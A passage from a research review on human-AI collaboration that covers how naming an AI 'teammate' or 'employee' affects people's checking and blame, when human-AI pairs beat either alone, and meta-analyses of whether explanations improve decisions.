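The other two studies assigned the label at random. In one, 485 students read about a newcomer, either a person or an AI, who joined their team as a "teammate" or as "support". Students rated the AI's agency, the ability to plan and pursue goals, at 4.68 on a seven-point scale when it was called a "teammate" and 4.35 when it was called "support". The difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.062), and the label made no difference for a human newcomer.

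In the last study, 505 students read about an AI described as either a "tool" or a "teammate". Those who read "teammate" attributed more agency and conscious experience to it. Students who saw more agency in the AI also rated it as more useful, easier to interact with and more appealing to use. But after the analysis controlled for these perceptions, the word "teammate" lowered all three ratings. For usefulness, the gain through agency was 0.10 points and the direct loss was 0.27. Such opposing effects can offset each other, and the word had no significant overall correlation with two of the three ratings.

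The paper suggests "support" as a safer name than "teammate". Neither experiment compared "support" with "tool", so there is no evidence that "support" is the better of those two. The students only read descriptions, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the respondents in each experiment, mainly for inattention.

*Cracking the Case Together* (2026) adds evidence from conversations with an AI during a mystery game. People who perceived the AI as a teammate or colleague felt more team cohesion and talked to it more collaboratively. As in the employee survey, these were people's own perceptions, so the findings do not show what would happen if a company imposed a label such as "teammate".

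### An AI on the organisation chart

Wiles and colleagues tested whether a label changes how well people check an AI's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 per cent of whom said that their employer already listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 813 of the managers took part in an experiment in which they had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five job descriptions or budget documents. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same in every group.

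The label had no significant effect on any main outcome across all 813 managers. Differences appeared among those whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | Drafts from an "AI tool" | Drafts from an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility given to themselves | 51% | 42% |
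| Share of responsibility given to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score counts both missed errors and false alarms. Managers who asked for a further review earned money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught more, so they had a reason to choose carefully. Accuracy did not fall in the same way when the drafts came from a human employee, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the result.

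Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label matters only where an "AI employee" is already an official role. This is plausible, but the subgroup was small. If it made up 23 per cent of the 813 managers, it had about 190 people split across three groups. The researchers also could not randomly assign managers to organisations with AI on the organisation chart. They found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern, but other differences between the organisations could still explain it.

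*AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee". A summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article by members of the research team and a colleague, gives the same figure for a study of more than 1,200 managers. Neither of these popular accounts mentions that the effect was confined to some of the managers. For most managers in the experiment, there is no sign that the "employee" label made them worse at checking.

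### Who answers for a mistake

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four studies with 1,801 participants, who held a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This is the opposite of what we would expect if having an AI on the team made it easier to pass on blame. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the story did not reveal which member was at fault. Participants then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members.

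In every study, participants gave the person more responsibility when the other team member was an AI than when it was a human. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points out of 100, with standardised effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.71. It appeared both when participants judged someone else and when they imagined themselves in the team. In the first study, they assigned themselves 47.8 points if their partner was an AI and 40.8 if it was a colleague.

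Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see the AI as bound by its instructions and the person as free to question or overrule it. In the second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all the mistakes were imaginary.

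The two groups of researchers made different comparisons, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Wiles and colleagues. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human partner with an AI partner and called the pair a team in both cases, so their studies do not test the effect of the word "teammate". In their experiment with managers, Wiles and colleagues mainly compared two names for an AI.

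The findings still conflict on one point. Among managers with AI agents on their organization chart, those with an AI employee took less responsibility than those with a human employee, whereas participants in the bank studies took more with an AI partner. One possible reason is that the bank studies presented the two partners as working on the applications together, while ALEX-3 had drafted the documents and the manager only reviewed them. Another is that managers who already work with official AI roles have grown used to treating the AI as the author.

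For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about their decisions to use language models. The interviewers did not bring up the words "tool" or "teammate", but participants made the distinction in their answers. They were comfortable with a model that made suggestions for a person to accept or reject. They hesitated when the model contributed to the judgement itself because, as one researcher put it, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore".

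In response, some teams narrowed the model's task or added a review step, and others abandoned systems they believed would have performed well. The designers found a teammate useful for brainstorming, where nothing is final. They were hesitant about who decides and who reviews, and renaming the system would not have settled either question.

### A teammate that students found less helpful

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared two roles for an AI teammate, using the same name for both. For five weeks, 17 student teams in a university course solved problems in a group chat with an AI called Alex Ivy, which decided for itself when to speak. In nine teams it challenged quick agreement and raised overlooked perspectives. In the other eight it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged their contributions, but its instructions barred it from proposing solutions or judging ideas.

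Students rated the supportive version as less helpful in every session analysed, by a large margin (a standardised effect size of 1.57). Yet those who used it used more words like "teammate" when discussing their sessions afterwards, though some also called it a "yes-man". Teammate language went with lower helpfulness ratings when the two groups of teams were compared. Within individual students, the link was too weak to pass the researchers' checks, so there is no good evidence that talking about the AI as a teammate leads students to find it less useful.

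The teams with the supportive version also reported worse collaboration than the others at first and better by the end. The encouragement may have slowly worked, but the teams that found the AI least helpful improved the most, and Nixon and colleagues point out that these teams may have bonded over having to put up with it.

The study gives designers a reason not to judge an AI by how much it seems like a member of the team. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, describes a similar "fluency trap", in which a system's fluency raises trust without improving decisions. Designers do better to ask what the person needs to see and change during the task, and when the AI should offer input. The experiments on labels cannot answer these questions, because they changed only the description of the AI.

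Those experiments give a company little reason to call its software a teammate or an employee. None of them showed that such a name improved people's work, and the experiment with managers suggests that it can weaken checking in some organisations. Wiles and colleagues recommend that any company that gives AI agents official roles name a person responsible for each agent's work, and set review standards that stop managers from asking someone else to check the work instead of checking it themselves. A company that calls its agent a tool could adopt both rules too.

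## When a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

A company can measure whether a person and an AI do better work together than apart. *Augmentation* means that the person does better with the AI than alone. *Synergy* means that the two together do better than either alone. If a loan officer judges 60 out of 100 applications correctly by herself and 75 with advice from a model, there is augmentation. But if the model alone would have judged 80 correctly, there is no synergy, and a bank that cared only about accuracy would do better to let the model decide.

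### Where a gain can come from

A person and an AI can together beat the better of the two only if they make different mistakes. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with 25 imaginary decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, but the person is right on 8 of the 13 that the AI gets wrong. A pair that always chose the better of its two answers would make only 5 errors.

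In the example, the pair makes 9 errors and the AI alone makes 13, so the result is synergy. The pair uses the person's right answer in 3 of the 8 cases where only the person was right, and it solves 3 of the 5 cases that neither could solve alone. However, it gets 2 cases wrong that the AI alone had right, and it misses most of the possible gain.

Hemmer and colleagues give two reasons why a person and an AI may judge the same case differently. They may have different information, or they may differ in what they can do with the same information. To test the first, they had people estimate house prices with an AI that was given only a table of facts about each house, while the people also saw a photograph. The pair's estimates were better than those of either alone. A loan officer who knows about an applicant's hospital stay has the same kind of advantage.

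### The condition for a two-option decision

For a decision with two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, a short formula shows when the pair beats the AI. Let *a* be the probability that the AI's advice is right. Let *p* be the probability that the person accepts the advice when it is right, and *q* the probability that the person overrules it when it is wrong. With only two options, overruling wrong advice always produces the right answer, so the pair is right in two situations:

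joint accuracy = *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*

The pair beats the AI if this is greater than *a*. Subtracting *ap* from both sides gives the condition

(1 − *a*)*q* > *a*(1 − *p*)

The left side is the share of all decisions in which the person corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which the person spoils a right answer. Suppose the AI is right 73 per cent of the time and the person accepts 90 per cent of its right advice. The person then spoils 0.73 × 0.10 = 7.3 per cent of all decisions. To make up for this, the person must overrule more than 0.073 / 0.27 = 27 per cent of the wrong advice. (It is a coincidence that the AI is also wrong 27 per cent of the time.)

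That sounds easy, but a person who overrules one recommendation in ten without being able to tell good advice from bad will overrule only 10 per cent of the wrong advice. The pair's accuracy then drops to 68.4 per cent. Rearranging the condition shows how well the person must discriminate:

*q* / (1 − *p*) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

In words, the person must be more likely to overrule wrong advice than right advice by a factor of at least the AI's odds of being right. The factor rises steeply as the AI improves:

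| The AI is right | Wrong advice must be this many times as likely to be overruled as right advice | Wrong advice the person must overrule, if they accept 90% of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 1.5 | 15% |
| 73% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 83% | 4.9 | 49% |
| 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 95% | 19 | impossible |

Synergy also requires the pair to beat the person alone. If the person would be right 81 per cent of the time without help, and *a* and *p* are as before, the person would have to overrule about 57 per cent of the wrong advice, so 27 per cent is not enough.

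The formula has limits. With more than two options, a person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so *q* must count only the cases that end with the right answer. The pair may also settle on an answer that neither proposed at first, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out. During a conversation, *a* can also change. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes how a language model's later answers can get better or worse after clinicians share their own diagnosis with it.

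### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence from before the spread of language models. It combines 370 standardised effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

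People with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, a medium-to-large effect. But the pair did worse than the better of its two members, by 0.23. On average, then, there was augmentation without synergy. The average hides large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Effect of combining, compared with the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
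| Decision tasks (choosing among set options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creation tasks was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero, but it did differ significantly from the result for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a part that needs insight with a routine part that a machine can do. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

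Showing people an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, had no significant effect on synergy or augmentation.

The last two rows of the table show the biggest contrast. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. A simpler possible explanation is that the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the arrangements they studied, so when the person was better, the better member of the pair also had the last word. The experiments cannot separate these two explanations because too few of them gave the AI the last word.

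### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two tasks from one study. In the first, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and in the second, they had to identify birds in photographs:

| | AI alone | Person alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The pair showed augmentation in both tasks but synergy only with the birds. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports the original experiment, which had about 25 people in each condition. The simulated AI answered 22 of 30 items correctly in every task, though participants read that it was 90 per cent accurate. The researchers concentrated its errors in two small groups of items. The figures of 69 and 90 per cent come from people who saw the AI's advice along with a warning on those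 items, such as a note that the AI was only 20 per cent accurate for this type. Without the warnings, the AI's advice did not significantly improve accuracy in either task.

In the bird task, the warnings helped where people could supply the right answer themselves. People could tell a red-bellied woodpecker from a red-headed one without the AI, but many followed its wrong answer when they saw the advice without a warning. Adding the warning brought their accuracy back up.

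In the task of spotting fake reviews, the warnings did not measurably help people on the reviews that carried them. Instead, people followed the AI more on the other reviews, where it was nearly always right. Yet the warnings contained enough information for synergy. The AI was right on 40 per cent of the reviews in one group with warnings and 20 per cent in the other. Since every review was either genuine or fake, anyone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, and followed it otherwise, would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews, or 87 per cent. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know how to act on a warning that the AI was probably wrong.

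A third task in the same study complicates the rule that pairs do well when the person is better. People identified satellite images with about 90 per cent accuracy on their own, far better than the AI, but its advice did not significantly improve their results, with or without warnings. They already caught its errors and could learn little from its advice. Being better than the AI is therefore not enough, because the AI must also be right in some of the cases that the person gets wrong.

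### How far the averages reach

The experiments in the meta-analysis differed so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. About 98 per cent of the variation in synergy came from real differences between the experiments rather than sampling chance. About 85 per cent of the effect sizes concerned decision tasks. The meta-analysis also excluded tasks that one partner cannot do alone, so it would not have included the Minecraft house, which the AI could not build without a person.

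Participants also had little opportunity to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the same 74 studies and finds that only 10 had any condition in which participants were told the right answers afterwards.

Publication bias probably does not explain the lack of synergy. Journals would be more likely to publish experiments in which people and AI worked well together, and statistical checks found no sign of bias in the synergy results. The checks did find signs of bias in the augmentation results, so the 0.64 figure may be too high.

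### Studies with language models

The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covers AI systems that gave a single prediction. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats that analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35, close to the earlier results even though the two analyses share hardly any studies. The intervals for the two synergy estimates overlap, so there is no good evidence that synergy has worsened.

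Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most research on generative AI still cannot show whether there is synergy. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining people's answers with a strong model's may improve accuracy very little. The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with people recruited online, using questions on subjects including science, long texts and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The model was right on 68.9 per cent of the questions and a majority vote of the people on 49.9 per cent. The researchers then used the confidence of the model and the people to choose between their answers. The best version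 of this method was right on 69.3 per cent, but the study was far too small to distinguish the 0.4-point gain over the model alone from chance.

The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Even this small possible gain was hard to achieve, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In a further test on questions where the model was unsure, people saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but where it was wrong the gain was 5.3 points and not significant. The participants had no special training, so experts might have done better.

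Results were more encouraging when people could converse with the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyses data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. People alone answered 55.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o alone and 39 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B alone. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the paper estimates that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

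People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older set of experiments in which 1,621 people received advice but could not reply to it. In those experiments, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every item that the AI got wrong. This suggests that being able to reply helps, though the two sets of data also differed in their tasks and AI systems. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so people would have less to add on questions like these.

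*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports synergy in a task where participants decided how much stock to order, starting from a conventional ordering algorithm's recommendation. When a language model revised that recommendation before the person decided, the average score was 0.534, about 10 per cent higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the person and the language model working separately. The experiment used only three patterns of demand, so it is hard to know how widely the result applies.

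In medicine, the results depend on what researchers compare the team with. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose cases. The clinician and a language model each made an assessment, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians reached 85 and 82 per cent accuracy in the two versions of this procedure, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. This is clear augmentation, but a comparison with clinicians working without the model cannot establish synergy, which requires the team to beat the model alone as well.

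An earlier trial with 50 physicians did include the model alone. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten suitable studies and concluded that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone, though the estimates are too uncertain to show how often they did.

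### When the AI is the stronger party

AI alone outperforms people on a growing number of tasks, as it did in the hotel-review example but not in the bird example. An article in Medical Economics cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians scored 15.9 per cent on a subset of those cases.

As *a* rises, a person can add less, at most 1 − *a*, and there are more correct answers to overturn. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways people make results worse when *a* is high. They lower *p* by rejecting correct recommendations because they do not understand them, or by interfering with work the AI already does better. They also lower *q* by accepting wrong recommendations because the system seems authoritative, and by becoming less watchful after a long run of correct answers.

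It is hard to tell whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone in a real workplace. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54 per cent of these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the second scan showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably mistakes, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots.

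If a person cannot tell the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones well enough, the AI can decide most cases and send people only those it is likely to get wrong. Finding those cases is the difficult part, as the experiment with GPT-5-mini showed. Another option is to divide the task into parts, which was associated with higher synergy in *AutoAnalysis*. Giving the person information that the AI lacks should also keep working as models improve, because even a better model cannot use facts it never receives.

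### Reasons other than accuracy

Average accuracy gives every error the same weight. A referee of the 2024 meta-analysis objected that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions to protect against rare, serious errors, and that an average does not capture this protection (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour). Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point in the published article and suggest measures that weight errors by their severity.

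The formula can take into account that some errors do more harm than others, as a missed clot does more than a needless second scan. Suppose an AI is right in 99 per cent of 10,000 decisions, and a person catches half of its errors but also overrules 1 per cent of its right answers. The AI alone makes 100 errors. The person corrects 50 of them and adds 99 new ones, so the pair makes 149. But if each of the AI's errors does ten times as much harm as one of the person's, the AI alone does 1,000 units of harm and the pair does 599.

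This argument for keeping a person involved holds only if the person catches the serious errors. A reviewer who encounters one error in every hundred cases may well stop looking for them. Neither the referee nor the meta-analysis gives data on how often people catch such errors.

There may also be reasons unrelated to error rates for not letting an AI decide alone. The law may require a person to decide, the AI's objectives may conflict with people's values, or it may seem wrong to leave a decision about someone's life to a machine. In such cases, Vaccaro and colleagues consider augmentation a useful measure. For example, a bank whose loan officers must make the final decision should first ask whether they decide better with the model than without it.

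## How much explanations improve decisions

To test whether explanations improve its loan officers' decisions, a bank has to give one group of officers a model's advice with an explanation and another group the same advice without one. Comparing officers who have the model with officers who don't can show whether the model improves decisions, but it can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because officers with the model get its advice as well.

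Some studies of explainable AI don't test whether people decide better with a prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first by themselves and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. Their accuracy rose from 57 to 65 per cent. They never saw the prediction without the explanation, so they might have improved just as much with the prediction alone.

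An experiment with three groups can separate the benefit of an AI's advice from the benefit of explaining it. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to judge from a photograph whether a meal's fat content was above a certain threshold. People were right 46.5 per cent of the time alone, 68 per cent with an AI's advice, and 74 per cent with advice and an explanation. The advice added 21.5 percentage points and the explanation another 6. Without the advice-only group, a reader might credit the explanation with the whole 27.5-point gain, more than four times what it added.

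This experiment is one of those that Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Five of the tasks in their data had all three groups:

| Task | Person alone | With advice | With advice and explanation | Difference the explanation made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat content of meals | 46.5% | 68.0% | 74.0% | +6.0 |
| Whether someone has a high income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | +3.0 |
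| Dog breeds | 68.1% | 79.9% | 80.1% | +0.2 |
| Toxic online comments | 54.4% | 52.5% | 52.4% | −0.1 |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% | −3.9 |

In the dog-breed task, the explanation was only a statement of how certain the AI was. For the toxic-comment task, the table shows results for the fullest of three kinds of highlighting.

### Two meta-analyses

Haag made both comparisons with a larger set of experiments, from 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose from fixed answers. He also rated how likely each study's methods were to bias its result, for example through how researchers assigned people to groups or later excluded them.

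| Comparison | Standardised effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice and explanation against no support** | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| **Advice and explanation against advice alone** | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
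| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The comparison with no support covers 4,589 participants, and the comparison with advice alone covers 7,706. The rows below the second break down the comparison with advice alone. Most of the benefit clearly comes from the advice, but subtracting one main result from the other does not give the advice's exact effect, because the two results come from partly different experiments.

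An effect of 0.09 is very small. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues used for the same comparison, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 5 to 12 percentage points. An effect of 0.09 would therefore raise accuracy by about half a point to one point, or at most about one more correct decision in a hundred.

Even this estimate may be too high. The 17 studies at low risk of bias gave an effect of 0.05, which was not significantly different from zero. The top of their interval is 0.14, so the average benefit in the better studies is probably below even the conventional threshold for a small effect. The four studies at high risk gave 0.28, and without them the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. The result for the middle group is hard to interpret because its published interval includes zero, which is inconsistent with its published p-value of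 0.02.

Feature attribution was the only type of explanation with a significant effect, but the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), so this result doesn't show that it is the best type. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a small benefit or a small harm.

Schemmer and colleagues reported in 2022 that adding explanations to AI advice did not significantly improve decisions. Their estimate was 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30, based on 999 participants. Haag's estimate is almost the same, and it reached significance mainly because he had far more data. Both analyses are consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together.

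### What can hide behind a small average

If explanations help in some experiments and do harm in others, the average effect is of little use for predicting how they will work in a particular system. Statisticians call such differences between true effects heterogeneity. A common measure, *I*², estimates the share of the variation between results that is not due to sampling chance. In Haag's comparison of advice with and without explanations, *I*² was 50 per cent.

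A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall, whereas a confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74. On that estimate, adding explanations to a new system could make decisions moderately worse or considerably better.

Haag's larger data set suggests that most experiments differ less than this. When he removed the five most unusual results, *I*² fell to 15 per cent and the average stayed at about 0.10. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, but just five of the 68 results accounted for most of the disagreement. Large benefits in half of the experiments are therefore probably not cancelling out large harms in the other half.

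The effects of explanations can also cancel out within a single experiment. An explanation may help people when the AI is right and mislead them when it is wrong, or help some people and confuse others. A meta-analysis of overall accuracy cannot show either pattern.

Single experiments are usually too small to detect an effect as small as the average. With 100 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. For the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, it would need about 1,900 people per group. The experiments below are most useful for learning when explanations help, and a non-significant result in one of them does not prove that the explanation had no effect.

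### Beer, books and law school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier experiments that had reported gains from explanations, the AI alone always did better than people with its help. In a test with fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, people with the AI 74.6 per cent, and the AI alone 87.0 per cent. With such a strong AI, people become more accurate simply by agreeing with it more often. Haag's small average gain could have the same cause.

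Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions like those in US law school admission tests. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions. For the reviews, people earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90 per cent right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

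One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, given as a percentage. The remaining groups saw these and an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had counted most towards the AI's answer. For the law school questions, it was a written argument of one or two sentences. The figures below are the group averages that Schemmer and colleagues list, with the AI's own accuracy added:

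| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with recommendation and confidence | The same, with the AI's answer explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 84% | 90.5% | 92% |
| Law school questions | 58% | 65% | 69.5% | 68.5% |

Every group with the AI achieved synergy in all three tasks. None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over showing the AI's confidence.

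Bansal and colleagues then separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People accepted explained advice more often in both cases. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews, so a loss of about five points when it was wrong cancels out a gain of one point when it was right.

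Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes here and so learned to rely on it less, especially because they found out after each answer whether they had been right. When participants described how they worked, 30 per cent of those sampled in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent in the law school task.

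To test whether poor explanations were to blame, the researchers showed some groups explanations prepared by one of their team instead of by software. More people found these useful (53 against 38 per cent for beer reviews), but their answers were no more accurate. However, the researcher had chosen the most convincing phrase for each answer, including the wrong one, and for the law school questions a researcher had written an argument for every option. The experiment therefore shows that more persuasive explanations did not help, but an explanation that revealed weaknesses in the AI's reasoning still might.

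Comparing explanations with a confidence score was a demanding test, because explanations might have added more to a recommendation with no confidence score. Explanations may also have had benefits besides accuracy, since some participants said that the highlighted words helped them skim the reviews.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Unlike online workers judging beer reviews, clinicians have special training and a lot at stake, and an explanation might let them notice that a model is using the wrong evidence. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays.

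In a study described by Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, researchers deliberately trained some models to make biased predictions. One such model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had used to make its prediction. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features, such as older patients' low bone density.

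Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven lost points, but this difference was not significant. The interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. But it does not show that heatmaps are a dependable safeguard, even when they highlight the wrong evidence. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. For example, they cannot tell from a bright patch over a bone that the model is responding to the patient's age.

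Explanations made little difference here, whereas in the beer and law school tasks they made the effect of wrong advice worse. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment with heatmaps that had a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with its predictions and 88.5 per cent when they saw heatmaps too. The gain from adding heatmaps was not significant.

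### Explanations from language models

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which might suit doctors better than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from the older model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

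Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis, a much larger gap than in the heatmap experiments. Some of this gap may be due to differences in the advice itself. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, and GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of the cases when it did so, against 75 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis. That one extra correct case out of 20 could account for up to five of the 7.2 points if the radiologists followed the advice.

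Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. That advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, but they point out that this also removes the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. A cleaner experiment would fix the diagnosis beforehand and vary only the accompanying text.

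In at least one clinical experiment, clinicians who received explanations did better overall at accepting correct AI recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes this experiment but also lists it among three studies that linked reliance on the AI to problems such as over-reliance.

### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) shows how much individual reactions to explanations can differ. Nine sonographers and a doctor estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. An AI model's explanations compared parts of each image with images from its training data, roughly as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like others seen at 30 weeks.

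Each participant judged 65 images at each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 days with its estimates and 14.3 days with explanations as well. The improvement from adding explanations was not significant. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying its estimates.

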